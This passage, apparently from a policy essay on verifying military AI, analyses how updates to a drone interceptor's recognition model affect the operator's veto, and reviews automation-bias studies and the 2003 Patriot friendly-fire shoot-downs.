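The standard would also need to specify what the log must contain, how long units must keep it and who may read it. It would also have to specify who can suspend a version. The base commander should be able to suspend it immediately at that base. An office outside the programme should be able to suspend it everywhere, and only that office should be able to lift a suspension it has imposed. A commander under attack might still have to use a suspended version if nothing else could protect the base, but would have to record the reason.

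Much of this agrees with CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary of 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts developed over nearly two years. The practices include continual testing, a plan for validating simulations, data collection during operations, and ways to check whether a deployed system still meets its goals. They also include a rigorous process for dealing with hazards before an armed force uses a system in a new context or after significant changes in its surroundings. The summary does not define "significant", set an error limit or give anyone the power to suspend a weapon, perhaps because experts from rival countries found it easier to agree on general wording.

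The 22 practices also include ideas that are not in the interceptor example. The experts suggest international standards for investigating serious incidents, and want states to publish parts of their testing process. Publishing these parts would not reveal when a particular weapon performs badly, so it avoids some of the objections to releasing test results.

Regan and Davidovic come closer to addressing when a weapon should be retested. They want testers to determine when changes have effectively produced a new weapon that needs a new evaluation, and when only a component needs one. They offer no measure for this, but a limit on how far behaviour may depart from the reviewed version would provide one. They also want testers to compare a weapon with the alternatives, including a human. This comparison matters when an authority considers suspending a weapon, because version 5.1 might exceed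 its limit at dusk and still be safer than version 4 or a tired gun crew.

They are more doubtful about numbers. They think it may be necessary to accept some risk of failure instead of insisting on precise quantification, and to concentrate on making weapons fail harmlessly. That is reasonable where the possible situations are too varied to count. But an error limit requires only enough evidence to show that the error rate is below an agreed figure, not a precise estimate. Where a programme cannot produce that evidence, the standard could restrict the weapon to conditions in which it can.

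## How does a change in the weapon affect the person who supervises it?

Before a new version of the interceptor's recognition model takes control of the launcher, engineers rerun tests, fly target drones and compare error rates. The operator who holds the veto still relies on experience with the old version. After months at the screen, a good operator knows that the old version is less reliable at dusk and rarely makes mistakes in daylight, and so watches more closely at dusk. An update can immediately make that knowledge wrong by changing the conditions in which the model makes mistakes.

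### Supervision as a second check

Suppose that the interceptor proposes a wrong engagement, such as a shot at a friendly drone, with probability e, and that the operator stops a wrong engagement with probability v. The human-machine team then carries out a wrong engagement with probability:

team error = e(1 − v)

Suppose e, the weapon's error rate, is 1.0 per cent and v, the share of wrong shots the operator stops, is 0.9. In 10,000 engagements the weapon proposes 100 wrong shots. The operator stops 90 and ten go ahead. An update then cuts e to 0.8 per cent, but v drops to 0.5. The weapon now proposes 80 wrong shots and the operator stops 40. The team's error rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.40 per cent, even though the weapon has improved.

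An operator can stop a smaller share of wrong engagements after the model is retrained without becoming any less careful. Suppose the operator studies every picture at dusk and stops 95 per cent of wrong engagements then, but only glances at the screen in daylight and stops 45 per cent. Engineers retrain the model to fix its weakness at dusk, and the new version makes more mistakes by day.

| Per 10,000 engagements | Operator stops | Old version: wrong proposals | Old version: wrong shots | New version: wrong proposals | New version: wrong shots |
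|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At dusk | 95% | 90 | 4.5 | 8 | 0.4 |
| In daylight | 45% | 10 | 5.5 | 72 | 39.6 |
| Total | | 100 | 10 | 80 | 40 |

The operator behaves exactly as before in each condition, but overall v falls from 0.9 to 0.5 because most errors now come when the operator is not looking for them. The operator's trust was calibrated to the old version, so with the new one it is too low at dusk and too high by day.

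The update leaves the team no worse off only if v stays at 0.875 or above, so a fall of just 2.5 percentage points cancels the whole benefit. A bigger improvement in the weapon would allow a larger fall in v. If the update had cut e to 0.1 per cent, the weapon would have made no more wrong shots than the old team did, even if the operator vetoed nothing. The veto is still useful in the example, because without it the new version would fire 80 wrong shots instead of 40, but a commander who still expects ten is underestimating the number by a factor of four.

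An operator can also stop correct engagements. One who vetoed everything would have a perfect v but leave the base undefended. Wrongly stopping 5 per cent of the 9,900 correct engagements would spare 495 attackers, so v is of little use without the rate of wrongly stopped engagements.

### An update that helped the model and hurt the team

A computer game produced the same effect in real people. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, hired online workers to sort box-like objects into defective and sound ones with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players could see an object's colour, shape and size, but these did not reveal whether it was defective, so players could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. For each object, they either accepted Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents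 if it was wrong, or used a perfect checking tool and earned nothing.

Marvin's advice was right 80 per cent of the time at first. At that rate, a player who always accepted it would earn nothing on average. After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some players, Marvin now made only some of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares, and these teams improved. For others, the more accurate Marvin made new kinds of errors, and their teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had not changed. Their scores dropped after the update and settled again as the players learned the new pattern.

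An outdated picture of the machine can cost a player most of their earnings. A player who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails earns 3.2 cents per object on average. If the new errors all fall outside the old pattern and the player carries on as before, the player checks 20 per cent of the objects needlessly, accepts 65 per cent correctly and 15 per cent wrongly, and earns 0.2 cents per object. With full knowledge of the new pattern, the same player would earn 3.4 cents.

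Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made every model more accurate, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model failed on 60 per cent of the cases the old model had got right. Models trained on 200 examples are crude, so an update to a mature weapon would probably cause far fewer errors of this kind.

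The compatibility score also looks too good when a weapon makes few errors. In the earlier comparison on 10,000 recordings of friendly drones, version 4 was right on 9,950 and version 5 got 32 of those wrong, which gives a score of 99.7 per cent. But version 5 made 52 mistakes in all, so 62 per cent of the errors its operator has to catch are ones that version 4 did not make. The percentage of errors that are new is more informative to a supervisor, especially if testers break it down by type of drone and time of day.

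Engineers can train a model to avoid new errors. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = L + λD

L is the ordinary loss, and D is the same loss counted only on examples the old version got right. With λ at 1, a mistake on one of those examples counts twice as much as any other mistake. In their tests, a moderate penalty improved compatibility somewhat and reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. For the interceptor, an extreme penalty would preserve the operator's habits but sacrifice the improvement at dusk that the update was meant to deliver.

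Another option is to fit the penalty to each user's own experience. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) found that this improved the trade-off by around 20 per cent on average and by up to 300 per cent for some users. This approach suits a film recommender better than a weapon, because each operator's version would need its own tests.

### Who follows wrong advice?

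Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser on their team then usually offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it, and whether the advice was right.

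People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was often sensible, and these figures measure reliance more than bias.

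In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In the easier rounds, where careful inspection could reveal the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

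Military training may not fully explain this large gap. The public group got only 52 per cent of its practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 per cent. People who are guessing have good reason to follow an adviser. The adjustment accounted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill crudely. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

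The 8.3 per cent rate leaves out people whose first answer was already wrong and happened to match the advice, so it does not mean that v is above 0.9. If first answers in the timed rounds were as accurate as in practice, 23 per cent of the cadets' answers would have been wrong before any advice arrived, and another 8 per cent would have become wrong afterwards. By this rough estimate, v was about 0.69 for the cadets and 0.34 for the public.

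Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44 per cent for cadets and 45 per cent for the public. These percentages need caution because the number of trials behind them roughly matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If those rounds were included, many of the "rejections" are cases in which the person had no reason to change their answer. In that case, the data support the finding about wrong advice much better than the finding about aversion to good advice.

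An operator with a veto also has a different task from the participants in these experiments. They formed an opinion before they saw the advice, and if they did nothing, their own answer stood. The interceptor's operator sees the weapon's label first, and if the operator does nothing, the weapon fires. Failing to veto a wrong shot is an error of omission, which Kahn and colleagues say their design could not assess. They also cite research in which people attached less blame to harmful inaction than to harmful action. An operator who shares that attitude may find it easier to allow a doubtful shot than to veto one that might have saved the base.

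### What a veto is worth under pressure

Suppose the operator needs four seconds to check a target and has eight seconds before the launcher must fire. With one or two drones, the operator can check them all and v is 0.9. With four, the operator can check only half, so v falls to 0.45. With eight, it falls to about 0.23. If e stays at 1.0 per cent, the team's error rate rises from 0.10 per cent with one drone to nearly 0.78 per cent with eight. The veto therefore loses most of its usefulness in attacks by many drones, which the base bought the weapon to stop.

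The arithmetic is the same if one operator supervises four interceptors that each track one drone. Real operators would probably do worse, since they also lose time moving between screens. A display that put the targets with the lowest confidence scores first would help, provided that the model gives low scores to the targets it gets wrong.

The experimental evidence on these effects is thin. In the study by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But in those rounds they had less time and could not see some features of the aircraft, and the harder rounds always came after the easier ones, so time pressure may account for only part of the rise. Relying on an adviser is also reasonable when a decisive feature is hidden. Neither this study nor the one with cadets varied the number of systems a person had to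 watch.

Armed forces are nevertheless using AI to make more decisions with fewer people. According to an earlier study that Kahn and colleagues cite, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting aid, to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Maven advises commanders and doesn't fire weapons, but the need for fewer people is also an obvious attraction of supervised weapons.

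Some formal safety analyses assume the operator's response. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a mathematical model of an air taxi with a pilot and a software co-pilot. They proved, for example, that if the pilot rejects a warning that a sensor is unreliable, the aircraft keeps using that sensor. Their model includes a "guarantee" that the pilot responds to such warnings, and they left late or missing responses to future work. They concede that engineers cannot place requirements on a person, and suggest checking the assumption with people in a simulator. Until someone does, the proof covers only flights on which the pilot responds as expected.

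A veto button lets an operator stop a shot, but whether the operator uses it depends on time, workload, attention and knowledge of the current version. The operator in the US delegation's remark, who reflexively approves every strike, has a working button but a v close to zero. Firlej and Taeihagh note that, under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended should request further input or break off. But this safeguard would not be triggered by a model that confidently mistakes a delivery drone for an attacker.

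### When the machine outperforms its supervisor

If updates keep improving the interceptor, its model may eventually recognise drones better than its operator does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how teams perform when the AI is better at the task than the person. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

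On average, the teams of a person and an AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. When the AI was better than the person, the team did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When the person was better, the team did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone.

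In one experiment, teaming people with an AI gave less accurate results than the AI alone on one task and more accurate results on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an operator becomes worse at choosing which shots to stop once the model is better at the task than they are.

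The veto can still be useful. Most of these experiments measure overall accuracy, which counts a wrongly rejected answer as heavily as a wrongly accepted one. But a veto can only stop shots, so it cannot raise the number of wrong engagements above what the weapon would carry out alone. A poor supervisor does harm by stopping shots at real attackers. A base commander who fears shooting down an airliner far more than losing a hangar may accept that risk.

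Results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, and Vaccaro and colleagues could account for only some of that variation. They were worse for decision tasks, a category that includes choosing whether to fire, than for tasks in which people created something. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work beforehand, giving the person and the AI the parts each did best. Their combined result was positive but too uncertain to rely on.

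### From paid volunteers to trained crews

Unlike these volunteers, crews know their equipment, rehearse together and have far more at stake than a few cents or the cadets' bonus points. These differences should raise v, but crews also see mistakes less often, which should lower it. Marvin was wrong on 15 to 20 per cent of objects, and players found out after every choice. At 15 per cent, a player meets about 11 mistakes in 75 rounds. At an error rate of 0.8 per cent, the interceptor's operator would need about 1,400 engagements to meet as many, and might never learn that some of them were mistakes. The game therefore probably makes relearning after an update look much quicker than it would be at a real base.

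Rare errors may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review's finding that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An update that lowers e could therefore also lower v, even if the remaining errors stayed where they were.

Cadets are closer to weapon crews than online workers are, but they were not defending anything, and their task was a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. Air-defence crews sit through long, quiet watches that can end in a few seconds of confusion, and a survey cannot easily reproduce their fatigue and fear. The mechanism in the game should still apply to these crews, because any supervisor who learns from experience can learn something that an update makes false. But the size of the effect will not transfer, so no published laboratory figure for v can replace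 a measurement on the crew in question.

### How to test a crew and its weapon together

A weapon that makes fewer errors can still lead to worse results if its supervisor finds those errors harder to correct. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, the summary of a conference session in Seoul, suggest that an AI that is 95 per cent reliable but whose errors people struggle to correct may do worse in practice than one that is 90 per cent reliable and easier to supervise. If operators catch half of the first system's errors and 80 per cent of the second's, uncorrected errors remain in 2.5 per cent of cases with the first and 2.0 per cent with the second. Many military systems are designed on the assumption that a person will step in when the machine errs, but according to Helmer and colleagues, testers generally do not check that assumption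 effectively.

Such a test needs human participants, and Helmer and colleagues expect testers to get tens of them at best for most systems. Simulated operators can't replace them because nobody has yet validated a way to model operators. To learn how an update affects the interceptor's crews, testers need participants with long experience of the old version, because newcomers have no outdated habits and would make the update look harmless.

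At an error rate of 0.8 per cent, operators would see only 20 wrong proposals in about 2,500 engagements, so testers have to insert errors deliberately. If they insert too many, operators will expect them and the test will overestimate v. A reasonable compromise would be to give 40 operators 200 simulated engagements each, including two wrong proposals per operator, for a total of 80 chances to veto an error. Because one operator's two responses tend to be similar, the 80 responses might carry only as much information as 67 independent ones.

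This is enough to reveal a large fall in v. Testers need only about 20 independent wrong proposals for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.5, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. But in the first example, the team became worse once v fell below 0.875. Detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.875 takes about 2,500 wrong proposals for each version, or more than 1,200 operators with two each, so a realistic test can't confirm that a better model has made a better team.

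The programme should therefore credit the veto with only as much protection as the test supports. Suppose that the 40 operators stop 68 of the 80 wrong shots, or 85 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, v, the share of wrong shots that operators stop, is then above roughly 0.78. If e, the weapon's own error rate, is 0.8 per cent, the programme can claim a team error rate below about 0.18 per cent. If the crew has not been tested on the new version, the programme should set v at zero and claim 0.8 per cent.

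A single score would hide too much, so testers should record several things for each type of target and condition:

- the share of wrong engagements that the operator stops
- the share of correct engagements that the operator wrongly stops
- the time from the first display of a target to the veto
- the operator's forecast, before each scenario, of whether the weapon will get it right
- workload and fatigue, from eye tracking and the operator's own reports
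- the operator's accuracy with the weapon's labels switched off

Operators' forecasts of the model's accuracy directly measure their calibration. If operators expect version 5 to be right on 99.5 per cent of delivery drones, as version 4 was, but it is right on 94.5 per cent, testers can see the gap before it causes an accident.

Operators' accuracy without labels matters because, if a version is suspended, the programme plans to have the operator approve every shot at dusk. Someone who has watched a good model for a year may have had little practice at identifying drones unaided. Even with no time limit and all the features in view, the cadets were wrong in almost a quarter of their practice rounds, though they had only just learned the task. Crews need regular drills without the model, and testers should also test the handover, since Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a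 system and its operator can introduce failures. If crews do badly in these drills, ordering them to take over may be more dangerous than keeping the faulty version in use.

Parts of the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems cover human-machine teams, but the guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. If the interceptor's operator used a separate program to judge which shots to stop, the guidebook would not cover that program, even though it could change v as much as a new recognition model could.

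### Can interfaces and training restore calibrated trust?

Defenders of supervised weapons can reply that these problems come from bad design and poor preparation. A good screen would show the model's confidence and the basis for it, and a trained crew would know when to doubt it. The crew's trust would then match the weapon's reliability again soon after each update.

The evidence that a better interface improves supervision is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well teams performed, though the experiments varied so much that a particular interface may still work well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which the most effective designs made people check the machine's output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. An operator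 with eight seconds and eight drones has little time for independent checking.

The evidence for training is stronger. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and were more sceptical of the claim that AI is more accurate than people. But Kahn and colleagues found that individual differences in AI knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice, so a general course on AI might not reproduce the cadets' advantage. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short course might even increase reliance on AI, although they compared different people rather than following the same people through training.

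More specific training should work better. Helmer and colleagues propose that testers share their results with the system's users after each update. Interceptor crews would learn that the new version performs better at dusk but worse with delivery drones by day, and would practise on recordings of its mistakes. With ten operators at each of 30 bases, a two-hour session takes 600 working hours per update, or 31,200 hours a year if updates arrive weekly. The programme could avoid much of that by retraining crews only when the pattern of errors changes, which is another reason to measure that pattern. Crews can prepare only for the errors that testers have found.

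The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), whereas the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But chance decided whether the advice was right under either description, so the label the cadets trusted had no connection with accuracy. A commander would want officers to respond to evidence of testing, as long as it applies to the software they are using. If the screen still shows "extensively tested" because version 4 was, they may trust version 5 more than an untrained person would. The display should show which version is running and the conditions in which testers have tried it, and should mark all other conditions as untested.

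## What do failures of weapons under human supervision show?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the operators believed they were shooting at an Iraqi missile.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). It distinguishes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as Directive 3000.09 later defined the term. The 2003 software classified targets by programmed criteria such as flight profile, so its failures do not show how a learned model fails.

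### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

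The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because engineers had based them on the many types available worldwide rather than on those Iraq had. A descending Tornado met these criteria. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system, and had done little to teach them to recognise false alarms.

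The transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit did not always display such a failure. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew worked largely cut off from headquarters.

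US Central Command gave a narrower account than the British board. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found no negligence. Five of the board's eight factors concerned the Patriot, its crew or their rules.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. Hawley writes that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". UPI (2003) reported that a British commander assured his aircrews there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement".

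On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when, by Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker picked up one of the F/A-18s, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

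Central Command's public summary gives a different version. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes it, one battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and told the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. A second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at it. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a missile.

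Hawley's version fills that gap, and he had inside knowledge from the army's later research. But he wrote it 14 years after the accidents, which also vindicated him, because he had warned the army against automatic mode in 1992. In both versions, several people agreed there was a missile when there was none, and their agreement was not independent evidence of one.

The accounts also differ about the crews' conduct. Hawley says the crews did what the army had trained them to do, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the investigators found violations of standard launch procedures. The public summary gave no details of the violations.

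If Hawley is right about the order, the safeguard introduced after the first accident helped to cause the second, and this required no change to the software. Under the new standby procedure, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, and the man who gave it either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A transition matrix of the kind described in Directive 3000.09 would have revealed the problem if it had included the launchers' status, and so would an hour's rehearsal with a crew.

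### What earlier tests had shown

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Studies that Hawley took part in before its introduction in 1984 suggested that its engagement rules were too brittle for automatic use against aircraft, and the army at first told crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else. Its apparent success led the army to rely on it. A change of use like this should trigger new verification and validation.

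Exercises gave repeated warnings:

- In 1988, testers jammed radio and IFF signals. Patriot batteries then "fired on" half of the friendly fighters that strayed into their zones, compared with 6 per cent when IFF worked, according to a study that UPI cites.
- In 1993, an exercise with aircraft and missiles in the same airspace produced levels of simulated friendly fire that the National Research Council called unacceptably high.
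- Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, reported that Patriots also engaged friendly aircraft in exercises in March 2000 and April 2002.

In a simulation study presented in 1995, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, and hostile ones for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing reduced the likelihood of friendly fire by 86 per cent without letting additional hostile aircraft through. But the rule was for aircraft, and the crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was coming for them. They had about a minute in all, so waiting 60 seconds would have used up nearly all their time.

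Some tests were also too small. The Pentagon's operational test office explained in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System* that the initial operational test of the newest version had only one flight simulator, so it could examine only one battery at a time. Such a test cannot show whether two batteries and a command centre would confirm one another's errors.

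Even so, the army had evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005) wrote that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly in the war and that many training exercises had shown the same weakness. The board remained "puzzled" why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons, with most serious evaluation coming just before a formal decision, when little time or money remains for redesign.

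This qualifies the argument of Firlej and Taeihagh. A standard that only required more tests would have given the army more bad results. To prevent these deaths, it would have had to require a consequence for a failed test, such as a ban on automatic mode near friendly aircraft until IFF met a set limit.

### Which causes could continuous verification have caught?

| Cause | Would repeated checks have revealed it? |
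|---|---|
| Missile criteria too broad for Iraq (Tornado) | Yes, if testers had run the flight paths of friendly aircraft through the software before the war |
| An order to make launchers ready that caused a shot (F/A-18, by Hawley's account) | Yes, in a rehearsal of the new procedure |
| Batteries and command centre that confirmed one another's error (F/A-18) | Only in a test with several batteries |
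| False track from interference (F/A-18, by Hawley's account) | Only if testers could reproduce the interference |
| Missing IFF codes at the battery (Tornado) | Yes, in a check of the battery's settings before operations, but not in a software test |
| Transponder failure (Tornado) | Not in a test of the Patriot; a radio check after take-off could have found it |
| Missing communications equipment (Tornado) | Unnecessary, since the absence was no secret; a standard could forbid automatic fire without it |
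| Training to fire early and trust the system (both) | Crew tests could measure the effect, but only new training and doctrine could remove it |
| Rules of engagement and air routes (Tornado) | No, these were decisions for commanders and planners |

The first three rows provide the strongest case for continuous verification. Their triggers were a move to a new theatre, a new procedure and a new combination of units, so a rule that required retesting only after software updates would have missed all three.

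Removing a single cause might have prevented either accident. For example, the British board concluded that a working encrypted transponder would have stopped the misclassification. But the broad classification criteria would have remained, so the system could still have misclassified another aircraft whose transponder was not responding.

Training and doctrine had a deeper problem: the Defense Science Board considered the largely automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. The board reported that in 30 days of war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries in the field, each battery averaged about one real engagement per 200 days on duty. Major General Michael Vane, the air-defence commander who asked for Hawley's help, described the operator's day as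 "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He does not reject automation, and accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. The record in Iraq supports him on both points, since the Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable success.

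### What changed after 2003

After the second shoot-down, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this, so the order practically took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

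The army added oversight to the chain of decisions before firing. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But according to Hawley, the army did not lengthen training much and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Britain began modifying the Tornado so that the cockpit would warn of every IFF failure, and introduced a check with a controller after take-off.

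Retesting became part of the Patriot's software cycle. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, recorded a user test of one software version that began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with a second regression test. In a later report, it warned that problems from that test could also impair the next version if the army did not correct them. The details are classified. Hawley adds that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced something new.

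### Newer accidents

Accidents from 2024 and 2025 involved technology closer to today's, but none of the three described here involved an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target.

In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Task & Purpose reports that the ship had mistaken two jets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship missiles. The crew of one jet ejected, and a missile narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) cites a 152-page Navy investigation that found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The *Gettysburg* is a crewed warship, so the accident shows that friendly fire can happen without an autonomous weapon. A crew with more training time and working equipment might have avoided it.

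The two accidents off California in 2025 involved uncrewed boats on trial for the US Navy. On 23 June, one boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. The team stopped for a safety review and added procedures.

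In July, a boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat struck it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained and verified videos of the collision and reported that rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the two vessels. An anonymous source with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and third-party autonomy software. If that is correct, the accidents illustrate the danger of pairing one company's vehicle with another's software, even when each works alone. Afterwards, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

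Neither boat was selecting or attacking a target, and tests are meant to find faults. The Ukrainian sea drones that encouraged the American programme are also weak evidence about autonomy, because Reuters describes them as primarily remote-controlled.

| Case | Degree of autonomy | Supervisor's role | Fault | Part played by a recent change | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Automatic classification; firing mode unclear | Crew fired after an IFF query | Aircraft classified as a missile | New theatre; no software change listed | High: published inquiry with flight data and wreckage |
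| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode, by Hawley's account | Command post ordered launchers to ready, or ordered the launch | False or misread missile track | New standby procedure, by Hawley's account | Medium: accounts conflict |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Crewed warship, not an autonomous weapon | Crew decided to fire | Jets taken for missiles | Unclear | High for the event; the Navy investigated itself |
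| Capsized support boat, June 2025 | Test vessel under tow | Captain of the towing boat | Unintended engine command | Unknown | Event confirmed by the Navy; origin of the command open |
| Boat collision, July 2025 | Autonomous test vessels | Officials were repairing the stalled boat | Software failures and human error | Unknown | Event on video; cause from one anonymous source |

### What an accident record leaves out

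In 2003, the Patriot hit friendly aircraft in two of the 11 engagements Hawley counts, or 18 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 52 per cent. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the rate is about 1 in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which makes the rate one in a million or less. All three rates are correct but have different denominators. Outsiders cannot calculate any of them for most weapons, because armed forces do not publish how often they use the weapons.

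The record also leaves out mistakes that somebody caught in time. The Register (2004) quotes a reporter who visited a Patriot command post during the war and saw a technician from the manufacturer burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The reporter said that the system sometimes displayed missiles that did not exist and sometimes labelled American aircraft as missiles. Without records of such events, analysts cannot separate the weapon's error rate, e, from the share of errors that operators stop, v. Two shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties are consistent with a weapon that misclassified one sortie in 1,000 and operators who stopped 95 per cent of the errors, in which case the software needs improving. They are equally consistent with a weapon that misclassified only two sorties and operators who stopped neither error, in which case the supervision needs improving.

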